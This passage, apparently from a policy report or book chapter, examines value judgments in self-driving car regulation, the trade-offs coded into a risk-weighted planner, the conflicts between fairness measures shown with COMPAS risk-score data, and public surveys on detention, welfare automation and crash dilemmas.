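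The principles have no order of priority, and they can conflict. The Highway Code advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 miles per hour. On a narrow road, a self-driving car that follows this advice may have to stay behind the cyclist for a long way, and the drivers behind may lose patience and overtake both. One respondent to the call for evidence similarly worried that overcautious cars would provoke aggressive driving. The draft does not specify how much inconvenience or indirect risk the car should accept to give the cyclist room.

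The sixth principle comes closest to a rule about who bears the risk. It includes minimising risk to occupants and other road users, and "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Suppose that 1,000 people a year are seriously hurt on a city's roads, 600 in vehicles and 400 on foot or on bicycles. If self-driving cars cut the first number to 300 but raise the second to 440, serious injuries fall by 26% overall, which satisfies the Act's aim of safer roads, but rise by 10% among pedestrians and cyclists.

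Whether the principle forbids this depends on the meaning of "disproportionate". A manufacturer could argue that a 10% rise for one group is proportionate given a much larger overall gain. The department's explanation is stricter. The department believes that the overall improvement "should not come at the expense" of any group's safety. If ministers mean that, they could delete "disproportionate". They would then have to decide what counts as a group, because almost any policy makes some group slightly worse off if the groups are small enough.

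The seventh principle includes being considerate around children, older adults and disabled people. This is compatible with the German ban on weighing people by age or physical condition if the car gives a child more room in ordinary driving but does not count the child's life as worth more in an unavoidable crash. Software that continuously calculates risk has no obvious point at which ordinary driving becomes an unavoidable crash, so its developers have to choose one.

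### After the consultation

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. A day later, the transport technology association ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supported the draft as a sensible foundation. As of early December, the government does not appear to have published a response. The transport minister told Parliament in June that it would be asked to approve the final statement in 2027 (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). The careful and competent standard is already in the Act, but the ten principles could still change.

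In the meantime, companies can apply to run driverless taxis under a permit scheme that the government opened in May 2026. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that the first service, run by Uber and the British company Wayve, did not use the scheme. Its cars operate under ordinary private-hire licences, which require a human driver.

The government grants permits for driverless services in London, but Transport for London must consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that Transport for London should have the licensing power. The committee doubted that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's streets. It also heard that some cars hesitate or make unexpected manoeuvres.

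### The UN regulation

Britain wants its standard to match a UN regulation on automated driving. Governments adopted that regulation on 24 June 2026, a week after the British consultation opened. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among its supporters. A UN official expects the regulation to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

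The regulation requires a car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system, show that the car poses no unreasonable risk, record safety data and report on its performance after sale. A meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) notes that the regulation relies more on these measures than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

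That approach suits a technology that no fixed list of tests can cover, but it gives manufacturers a large role in interpreting the standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes a British proposal from May 2026 under which manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the competent and careful level. They could compare the car with a model of a good driver or a list of good behaviours. An approval authority would still check the case, but the manufacturer would first propose what a careful driver does in a given situation, such as driving beside a cyclist.

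### The planner's cost function

Geisslinger and colleagues built a planner that encodes value judgments as formulas. At each step, it generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each poses to every road user. It then groups the paths by how acceptable they are and follows the one with the lowest penalty in the most acceptable group available.

The planner defines risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, and the planner calculates the probability from the uncertainty in those predictions. Harm ranges from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on the masses and speeds of the two parties and the angle and area of impact. The team used American crash records to fit separate harm estimates for people in vehicles and unprotected road users, and deliberately left out age and sex.

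The difference in mass alone puts most of the harm on the cyclist. In the team's formula, a collision changes each party's velocity in inverse proportion to its mass. If a car weighs 1,500 kg and a cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's velocity changes about 17 times as much as the car's.

The planner then applies a ceiling, the maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it and staying behind would not, the car stays behind. Every trip carries some risk, so a ceiling of zero would keep the car from moving. Somebody therefore has to choose a number, as with the threshold for detention. Below the ceiling, the planner adds up penalties for risk, discomfort and delay, so a quicker trip can make up for a little more danger. If no acceptable path exists, it considers only risk.

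The cost of risk combines four principles:

J_risk = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

- **J_B, the Bayes principle,** is the average risk across all road users.
- **J_E, the equality principle,** is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- **J_M, the maximin principle,** is based on the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely.
- **J_R, the responsibility principle,** reduces the weight of risks to people who helped to cause them, for example by breaking traffic rules.

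Each w is a weight. In a hypothetical case, a car can take one of two paths past a cyclist, with these expected harms in arbitrary units:

| | Occupant | Cyclist | Total | Worst-off person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Path 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

Minimising the total expected harm selects path 1. Protecting the worst-off person selects path 2, which lowers the cyclist's expected harm by one unit but raises the occupant's by three. With only the Bayes and equality terms, the weighted sum is 3w_B + 4w_E for path 1 and 4w_B for path 2. The car takes the path with the lower sum, so it takes path 2 if the equality weight is more than a quarter of the Bayes weight.

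A heavy equality weight can make the planner choose a path that puts one person at greater risk without making anyone safer. Suppose a third path exposes both people to 5 units. It is worse than path 1 for the occupant and no better for the cyclist, but the planner would prefer it for its equality if the equality weight were more than half the Bayes weight. Few people would want a car to do this, which is a reason to keep that weight low or to protect the worst-off in some other way.

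The maximin term also differs from protecting whoever has the highest expected harm. For example, path 1 might carry a 10% chance of a crash that does 10 units of harm to the occupant and 50 to the cyclist, while path 2 carries a 5% chance of a crash that does 80 units to each. The expected harms are the same as in the table, but the greatest possible harm is 50 on path 1 and 80 on path 2, so the maximin term favours path 1. An official who told engineers to "protect the worst-off" would have to say which of the two rules they meant.

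The responsibility term raises a different problem. It gives less weight to the safety of people who break the rules, because the team want to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of cars they know will stop. The discount is always less than 100%, so the person's safety still counts. But a child who runs into the road may also be breaking the rules, and most people would not want the car to give the child's safety less weight as a result. An exception for children would require the software to take account of age. The team leave the size of the discount to further research and debate.

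Many planners calculate risk only for their own car, so these questions never arise. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between road users' points of view. In the example above, path 1 is better from the occupant's point of view and path 2 is better from the cyclist's. Switching views makes the conflict visible, but somebody still has to choose which view the car acts on.

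Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 traffic scenarios and published the code, so anyone can inspect the formulas. Manufacturers have no duty to adopt the formulas and have a commercial reason not to, because buyers want a car that protects its occupants. The team warns that such a car can shift risk onto weaker road users.

### Driving style

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which requires human supervision, once let drivers choose a profile named Assertive that allowed "rolling stops", in which the car passes a stop sign without stopping. According to Tesla's 2022 recall report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car could do this only at all-way stops on roads with speed limits of 30 mph or less, when it was travelling at no more than 5.6 mph and detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

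Many human drivers do the same. The occupant saved a few seconds, and the remaining risk fell on anyone the cameras failed to see. After meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars and disabled the feature with a software update. A second recall in 2023 covered about 363,000 cars, partly because of how they behaved at stop signs and when speed limits changed.

In October 2025, Tesla introduced Mad Max, a profile for its driver-assistance software with higher speeds and more frequent lane changes. NHTSA asked the company for information and said the human driver remained responsible for obeying traffic law. That month it also opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that cars using the software had run red lights or driven against traffic.

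Tesla has renamed its FSD software Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Salisbury (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*, connects the new name with Tesla's attempt to get approval under UN rules for driver assistance, which are separate from the new regulation on automated driving. The British safety principles would not cover the software either, because they apply only to vehicles that can drive themselves without supervision.

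Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has faced similar choices. In 2014, when it was still a Google project, its lead software engineer told Reuters that the cars could exceed the speed limit by up to 10 miles per hour if the surrounding traffic did, because driving more slowly could be dangerous. In 2025, the company told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had made its cars "confidently assertive" to cope with busy streets in San Francisco. That December, it recalled its software after cars illegally passed stopped school buses. A regulator can act much more easily on a clear breach of the law like this than on an overtake that is lawful but impatient.

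Assertive driving can also benefit the public. A hesitant car can block a bus or lead the driver behind to attempt a risky manoeuvre, and the London Assembly Transport Committee worried about both congestion and road danger. But a company whose cars drive more assertively also gets faster trips and more fares, so its judgment that this style is safer needs outside evidence.

Tesla and Wayve also train neural networks on recorded driving. The values then come partly from the choice of recordings, even if nobody writes down a weight for the cyclist's safety. A network trained on typical drivers can learn to roll through stop signs because they do. Under the tenth British principle, data from human drivers should represent unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding drivers in comparable places in Great Britain. This would exclude the worst examples, but the company would still choose among sober,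 attentive drivers who differ in how closely they pass cyclists.

### Who decides and who can object

| | Who decides | Who can object |
|---|---|---|
| Law and guidance | Ministers, parliaments and governments at the UN | Anyone who answers a consultation, before the rules take effect |
| Cost function | Engineers who choose the formulas and weights | Approval authorities, and the public if the company publishes the code |
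| Style and training data | The company, and sometimes the occupant | Mainly regulators and police, often after the cars are on the road |

Law gives affected third parties the best chance to object in advance, though not all of them take it. The Department for Transport's 2025 call for evidence received 80 responses, according to its summary, *Automated vehicles* (2026). Eleven came from safety and road user groups, nine from insurers, seven from developers or manufacturers and none from disability groups. Some respondents complained that the planned system relies too heavily on safety cases written by manufacturers, without enough independent scrutiny.

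A cyclist can complain about a close pass by a self-driving car but may have no way to find out whether a weight, a driving-style setting or a mistake caused it. Even the police could not write a ticket when they stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn in San Bruno, California, in September 2025, because it had no driver. Starting in July 2026, a California law allows police to send the manufacturer a notice of such a violation.

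## Proofs that fairness measures conflict

Florida's open-records laws let journalists examine COMPAS, the reoffending score that Broward County used in pretrial release decisions. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested there in 2013 and 2014 with whether they faced new charges within two years. They concluded that the software was biased against Black people.

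Their story opened with two thefts of goods worth about $80 each. A Black woman of 18 with a juvenile record had taken a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend, and her risk score was 8 out of 10. A white man of 41 had shoplifted tools, and his score was 3, although he had served five years for armed robbery. Two years later, she had no new charges and he was in prison for stealing electronics from a warehouse. Two cases prove little, but the figures for the whole county showed a similar pattern.

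The percentages below are based on counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. ProPublica counted people as flagged if they scored 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, and as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Did not reoffend but had a flag (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
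| Reoffended but had no flag (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the two middle rows, which show that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants at nearly twice the rate of white defendants and missed white reoffenders far more often than Black ones. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, replied with the last row, which shows that a flag was right about equally often for both races, so a judge could read it the same way regardless of the defendant's race. The same held for individual scores. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) found in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that, among defendants who scored 7, 60% of white people and 61% of Black people reoffended.

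Both sides had their sums right. They disagreed about what it means for a score to treat two groups equally.

### The measures in dispute

- **Equal predictive value** means that flagged people go on to have the outcome equally often in each group.
- **Calibration** means that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in each group. A stricter version also requires the score to match the real rate, so that 30% of people with an estimated risk of 30% reoffend.
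- **Equal error rates** means that each group has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.
- **Statistical parity** means that the system flags the same share of each group.

Northpointe defended COMPAS on the grounds of equal predictive value, while other defenders pointed to calibration. ProPublica criticised it for unequal error rates. COMPAS also failed statistical parity, since it flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants, but that measure played little part in the dispute. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers statistical parity hard to justify for predicting reoffending, but better suited to hiring and admissions.

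Chouldechova also checked whether ProPublica's result came from its choice of cutoff or from differences in criminal records. Some critics had called the cutoff too low and suggested flagging only scores above 7, but large gaps in error rates remained at that higher cutoff. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

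### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova proved that a tool with equal predictive value cannot also have equal error rates when the groups' base rates differ. The proof needs only arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate, FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV the share of its flagged members who reoffend. In a group of N people, N × p will reoffend, and the tool correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) of them. Each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones on average. Multiplying these gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing by the N × (1 − p) people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

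FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ. Here is a hypothetical tool with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
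| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

Group A has more reoffenders, so it gets more correct flags. Since the same proportion of flags is wrong in both groups, it also gets more wrong ones. Group A has fewer non-reoffenders too, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal, the tool never flags anyone wrongly, or it never flags anyone correctly. The argument also applies outside criminal justice. If incorrect benefit claims were more common among self-employed people, a model that was equally reliable for both groups would flag a larger share of honest self-employed claimants for checks than of honest employees.

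The formula also shows how much of the gap in false positive rates in Broward County the base rates can explain. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for Black defendants as for white ones, its false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 38%, which is 15 points above the white rate. The actual gap was 21 points, so the difference in base rates made some gap unavoidable, but not one that large.

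*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores without a cutoff. It considered three conditions: the strict version of calibration, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

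To see why, let a be the average score of reoffenders and b the average score of non-reoffenders. Calibration makes each group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so p = p × a + (1 − p) × b in both groups. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

p₁ − p₂ = (p₁ − p₂) × (a − b).

If the base rates differ, a − b must equal 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, so every reoffender must score 1 and everyone else must score 0.

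The theorem applies to any way of assigning risks, including a judge's own estimates. A court that stops using its software therefore still faces the conflict, but no longer has scores to measure it.

### Newer proofs and longer checklists

Arguments like this one are older than COMPAS. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) reports that researchers who studied educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s had shown that several definitions of fairness were incompatible.

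*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines another conflict, between statistical parity and equal error rates. Suppose a tool flags 60% of reoffenders and 20% of non-reoffenders in each group. It will flag 40% of a group in which 50% of people reoffend, but 32% of a group in which 30% do. To keep error rates equal and also flag the same share of both groups, as statistical parity requires, the tool would have to flag reoffenders and non-reoffenders at the same rate, and it would then predict nothing.

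Fairness measures can also conflict when agencies that give out help measure benefits instead of errors. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) shows that different measures of whether help is equally effective for each group can be incompatible. Suppose housing support cuts one group's risk of homelessness from 80% to 60% and another's from 40% to 20%. Both risks fall by 20 points. But if the best available support could have cut the first group's risk to 40% and the second's only to 20%, the first group has received half of its possible gain and the second all of it.

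Smola and Smola proved that no finite list of tests can certify that a tool is fair. If two groups' data differ in any way, a tool can pass every test on the list and still fail another, even when the base rates are equal. For example, a score might put equal shares of men and women above 5 and above 8 but unequal shares above 6. They treat every difference between the groups as possible unfairness, a very demanding standard because some differences may be harmless. They also found that adding well-chosen tests reduces the worst disparity that can remain.

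When groups have different base rates, cleaning the data of every trace of group membership, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also removes everything that helps to predict the outcome. Removing only some of the information about group membership preserves some accuracy, but the trade-off gets worse as the base rates move apart.

### Choosing what to give up

Chouldechova describes three ways to respond to this conflict, and the Broward figures show the trade-off in each. The county could keep predictive values equal and lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to match the rate for white defendants. COMPAS would then miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. The county could instead equalize predictive values and false negative rates, leaving a gap in false positive rates of the kind ProPublica criticized. Or it could equalize both error rates by letting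 predictive values differ, for instance by using a higher cutoff for Black defendants.

She thinks the last option may be best in some cases. But a flag would then imply a different risk for each race, so judges who knew this would have a reason to interpret it differently depending on the defendant's race. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) says that an explicitly higher threshold for Black defendants would also break American discrimination law in many situations.

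The proofs give no reason to prefer any of these options, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one. Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021) note in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* that the system's designer has to choose with little guidance. A designer at a software company has no obvious authority to decide whether a county should accept more needless detentions or more missed crimes.

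The choice of fairness measure should take into account what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives flagged people the maximum penalty and everybody else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups is then the gap in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. With ProPublica's rates and penalties of zero or twelve months, Black non-reoffenders would serve an average of 2.6 months more than white non-reoffenders. If flagged people received help instead, the false negative rate would matter more, and white reoffenders would miss out on help more often than Black reoffenders.

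### Doubts about the base rates

One reply is that the conflict depends on base rates that nobody has measured properly. Broward County's base rates come from arrests, and police never identify many offenders. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015.

Uneven policing can make the recorded base rates differ even when the true rates are equal. Uneven checks on benefit claims can have the same effect. A court would then be giving up one kind of fairness because of a difference in policing. Statistical parity may appeal to people who distrust arrest records, because it can be checked without knowing who reoffended.

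This is a serious objection to treating the Broward figures as facts about crime, but it does not show that the true base rates are equal. Green, a critic of risk scores, believes discrimination has created conditions in which Black Americans face a higher risk of committing crimes, beyond any difference in arrests. If so, better records would reduce the conflict between fairness measures but not remove it.

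Base rates can also be wrong because of mistakes in assembling the data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found such a mistake in ProPublica's dataset. Correcting it lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45% to 36%. The error rates barely change, because each is calculated among people with the same outcome. Predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffended, changes more. By the formula, it falls from 61% to about 52% if the error rates stay the same.

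Adjusting the data until the base rates match does not solve the problem. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites research that did this with hiring data. The result appeared fair on the usual measures, but checking it against audit studies revealed a remaining disparity of about 10%. The paper warns that reporting only one measure can hide such trade-offs, and reports at least two for each of the eight fields in which it tests corrections.

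### Settling for nearly equal

Few courts would insist that two error rates match exactly. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) calculated which combinations of predictive value and error rates are possible when each measure may differ between groups by up to five percentage points. They found many such combinations when base rates differed by less than 20 points, as they do in Broward County.

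They then looked for fair selections in five real datasets on subjects such as school tests, loans and diabetes. In a mathematics test where the base rates of rural and urban pupils differed by 12 points, they could build a fair list of almost any length. In a German test with a gap of 18 points, they found none. In another test, a gap of 6 points was enough to rule out a fair list, probably because only 7% of pupils had the outcome. They built these lists knowing everyone's outcome, so the results don't show that a model could find fair selections in advance.

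Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that even approximate fairness requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The two results are compatible because the theorem is most restrictive when the permitted difference is close to zero, and a five-point allowance is much looser.

COMPAS could in theory have met this looser standard. With the figures for white defendants unchanged, a rule for Black defendants could have a predictive value of 64%, a false negative rate of 53% and a false positive rate of 28%. These three figures satisfy the formula, and each is within five points of the corresponding figure for white defendants. Compared with COMPAS, this rule would wrongly flag about 300 fewer Black defendants but miss about 470 more who reoffended. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the county weighs the two kinds of error.

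The tolerance is also a value judgment. A five-point limit would allow false positive rates of 1% and 6%, although people in the second group would face six times the risk of a false positive. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026), which proves further limits on what learning systems can achieve, compares groups by the ratio of their error rates instead of the difference. By ratio, the gap between 1% and 6% is larger than the gap in Broward County.

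### Judging decisions by their consequences

Corbett-Davies and Goel regard the theorems mainly as conflicts between flawed measures. They think a court should usually estimate each defendant's risk as accurately as it can, set a threshold by weighing the harm of detention against the crime prevented, and apply it to everyone. People with the same risk then get the same treatment.

They object to equal error rates because those rates depend on how risk is spread within a group, as well as on how the court treats people. Suppose everyone in one group has a 20% risk of reoffending, while in another group half have a 5% risk and half have a 35% risk, so both base rates are 20%. A court that detains people whose risk is above 30% would detain nobody in the first group and half of the second, including 41% of the people in the second group who would not have reoffended. To equalize the rates,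 the court would have to detain some people with a 20% risk or release some with a 35% risk.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that a single risk threshold for detention brings the greatest net benefit if every detention does equal harm and every violent crime does equal harm. Courts that want equal detention rates or equal false positive rates between races do best with a different threshold for each race. The team estimated how these separate thresholds would affect violent crime, using their own risk model and data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County, with 30% of defendants detained under every rule. Equal false positive rates led to an estimated 7% more violent crime by released defendants than a single threshold did, and equal detention rates led to 9% more.

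The single threshold, however, detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that most victims of violent crime know their attacker, which means that much of the harm from releasing dangerous people falls on the defendants' own communities. A rule intended to help Black defendants could therefore increase the number of Black victims. This is a strong argument against pursuing equal error rates for their own sake. It gives less support to any particular threshold, because the calculation covers only immediate effects and treats every detention as equally harmful. They accept that detaining Black defendants might do more social harm than detaining others, which could justify different thresholds for different groups.

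They also accept that calibration offers little protection against deliberate discrimination. In an example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and a court detains anyone with a risk of at least 30%. A malicious official uses criminal records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives every white defendant a risk of 20%. Every score is calibrated, yet the court detains only Black defendants. An auditor who saw only the scores and outcomes could not tell that the official had ignored white defendants' records.

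### Changing the institution around the score

Green argues that the conflict looks inescapable only because researchers study the moment of decision and take everything around it as fixed. Perfect prediction would satisfy both equal error rates and calibration, but if past discrimination had raised Black defendants' risk of offending, a larger share of them than of other defendants would still go to jail, which would be unfair.

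He proposes that governments first reduce the differences in risk through education, welfare and housing, all of which he cites as reducing crime, and that courts then make a high score less damaging by detaining fewer people and offering support. He reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and that reoffending did not rise. He also cites research in which detention prevented crime in the short term but made defendants more likely to offend later, with no net effect.

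Chouldechova's penalty formula supports the second half of this proposal. If the maximum penalty falls from twelve months to one, the average difference in penalty between Black and white non-reoffenders falls from 2.6 months to about six days, even though the score and its unequal error rates stay the same.

The first half is slower, and it doesn't help a judge who must decide a case today. Even a reformed court would want to detain some defendants because they are dangerous, and it would still need a threshold for deciding which ones. Green does not claim that any single reform would solve the problem, and he would still use the formal measures where neither the data nor the decision reflects a social hierarchy.

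## Surveys of what people want these systems to do

The fairness proofs do not settle how to weigh needless detentions against crimes, so researchers have asked the public. Their surveys ask people to compare the harm of jail with the harm of crime, judge whether an input is fair to use, trade accuracy for speed, or choose whom a car should hit. Each format limits the answers people can give, and some of the best-known results change with the format.

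### Comparing jail with crime

American constitutional law allows detention before trial when the government's interest in safety outweighs the defendant's interest in liberty, but it does not specify how to compare the two. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) tried to measure both on one scale. They asked people to imagine being both the detainee and the crime victim, and to say, for example, whether they would rather spend a month in jail or be the victim of a burglary. They avoided economists' usual method of converting such harms into money because a dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one.

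The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers differed little by race, gender or class. Stevenson and Mayson add in *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail* (The Appeal) that nearly a third of the sample had been in jail or had a loved one who had. These respondents' median answers were almost the same as everyone else's, so inexperience alone does not explain the aversion to jail.

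These answers imply a risk threshold for detention. By Corbett-Davies and Goel's rule, it equals the harm of the detention divided by the harm of the crime prevented. If the harm of jail grows in proportion to its length, the median answers give these thresholds:

| Crime prevented | Jail time judged equally bad | Threshold for 3 days in jail | Threshold for 30 days in jail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 1 day | 300% | 3,000% |
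| Robbery | 3 days | 100% | 1,000% |
| Aggravated assault | 30 days | 10% | 100% |

A threshold above 100% means that preventing one such crime would not justify the detention, even if the crime were otherwise certain to happen. A court could justify jailing someone for a month only if it were sure that this would prevent a serious assault.

No risk score comes close to that. Stevenson and Mayson cite a validation study of COMPAS in which only 2.5% of the highest-risk group were rearrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 such people for a month to prevent one of those offences. By the median answer, that would do 40 times as much harm as it prevented. Arrest records miss some crimes, but if police made arrests for only 46% of violent offences, the national clearance rate in 2015, the harm would still be about 18 times the benefit.

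The calculation counts only the direct harm to detainees and victims. It leaves out fear in the neighbourhood, the cost of jails and the effects on families, which Stevenson and Mayson expect to fall on both sides of the calculation. The comparisons also stop at aggravated assault, so they set no threshold for a defendant who might kill someone. If people thought a killing as bad as 50 years in jail, a one in 600 risk of a killing would justify a month's detention.

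Many people also believe that a defendant's suffering should count for less than a victim's. Stevenson and Mayson designed their questions to exclude this belief, because the law presumes defendants innocent and forbids punishment before trial, but they suspect the belief explains much of current practice. Based on the survey figures, to justify a month in jail for someone with a 2.5% risk of committing a serious assault, a court would have to give harm to the defendant one-fortieth of the weight it gives to harm to the victim. They accept that giving the defendant's harm less weight may seem just when the defendant is credibly accused of threatening a particular person, but a difference that large would be hard to defend openly.

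### Which inputs people think fair

People may object to the inputs a risk score uses, even if the score is accurate. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 people about the inputs used to predict criminal risk. Participants judged whether each input was fair to use and rated it on eight properties, including whether it was reliable, relevant, private and under the defendant's control, and whether using it could create a vicious cycle. The team could use a participant's ratings of the eight properties to predict, with more than 85% accuracy, whether that person would call the input fair.

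Discrimination was therefore only one of several concerns. A county could remove race and gender from its score, as the PSA's designers did, and people could still object if it used private information or factors beyond a defendant's control.

Participants often disagreed about whether an input was fair. Some of that disagreement may be about facts. Two people might both reject inputs unrelated to crime but disagree about whether a friend's arrest record is related. Evidence could help settle that question, but not whether the PSA should add points for youth, which predicts arrests but which nobody chooses.

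### Speed and mistakes in benefit decisions

Automated benefit decisions can bring help sooner, but they can also wrongly deny claims. For *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) surveyed more than 3,000 people in the United States and Britain about this trade-off. The public as a whole would accept a modest loss of accuracy for faster decisions, but claimants were less willing than non-claimants to accept AI in the benefit system.

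Non-claimants also overestimated how willing claimants would be to make the trade, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. So asking the general public to imagine being claimants is a poor substitute for asking claimants.

An average can hide this difference because claimants are a minority. In a hypothetical survey of 100 people, 90 non-claimants would accept a loss of ten percentage points in accuracy, and ten claimants would accept a loss of two. The mean acceptable loss is 9.2 points and the median is ten. An agency that used either figure would give non-claimants roughly what they want and impose the extra mistakes on claimants.

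The results do not transfer directly to fraud and error checks such as the Universal Credit reviews. In the surveys, claimants would get a faster decision in return for the risk of a mistake, but an honest claimant gains almost nothing from a review. So claimants might accept less inaccuracy in a system that picks people to check than in one that pays them sooner.

### Approving of a car but not buying it

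People's answers about cars also depend on whether they imagine being harmed themselves. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys of 1,928 Americans in total. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so the sample did not necessarily represent the country.

In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of lives saved. In the third, people imagined themselves in the car with a family member or a co-worker. Even with a family member aboard, they rated the sacrifice as moral on average, though less so than when they imagined riding alone.

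They were much less willing to buy such a car. On a scale up to 100, the median likelihood of buying was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and their companion to minimise deaths, and 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. In another survey, people divided 100 points among different algorithms. The one that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points both as a moral choice and as a choice for other people's cars, but 33 as a choice to buy.

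Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because everyone gains if other people's cars minimise deaths, but each buyer has a reason to choose a car that protects its passengers. Governments often solve such problems by imposing one rule on everybody, but participants disliked that solution. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 21 if the government required cars to minimise deaths and 59 if it did not.

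The team therefore warned that regulation could lead to more deaths by delaying safer cars. Suppose self-driving cars would prevent 500 deaths a year, and a rule requiring them to minimise deaths in unavoidable crashes would save five more lives a year. If the rule delayed the cars by one year, it would take 100 years to save as many lives as the delay had lost. If the rule did not affect sales, it would save lives from the start.

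The surveys cannot show how long the delay would be. People stated their intentions just after imagining a crash that killed them or their child, and Bonnefon and colleagues said that attitudes to such a new issue might change. Passengers in a driverless taxi do not buy the car, so answers about buying may reveal little about whether people would ride in one. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) cautions more generally against drawing early conclusions from surveys of this kind.

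### The Moral Machine

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, extended this research beyond the choice between pedestrians and passengers to many other features of the people at risk. Their online game, launched in 2016, attracted 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories. Users saw a car with failed brakes and chose between two outcomes, each killing a different group of one to five characters. Each session had 13 such dilemmas.

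The software varied nine features of the dilemmas, including the number of characters, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were people or pets, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Because several features changed at once, the team could estimate how much each one influenced the choice while averaging over the others. For example, users were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the old, which means they spared the young about three times out of four when choosing between a young group and an old one.

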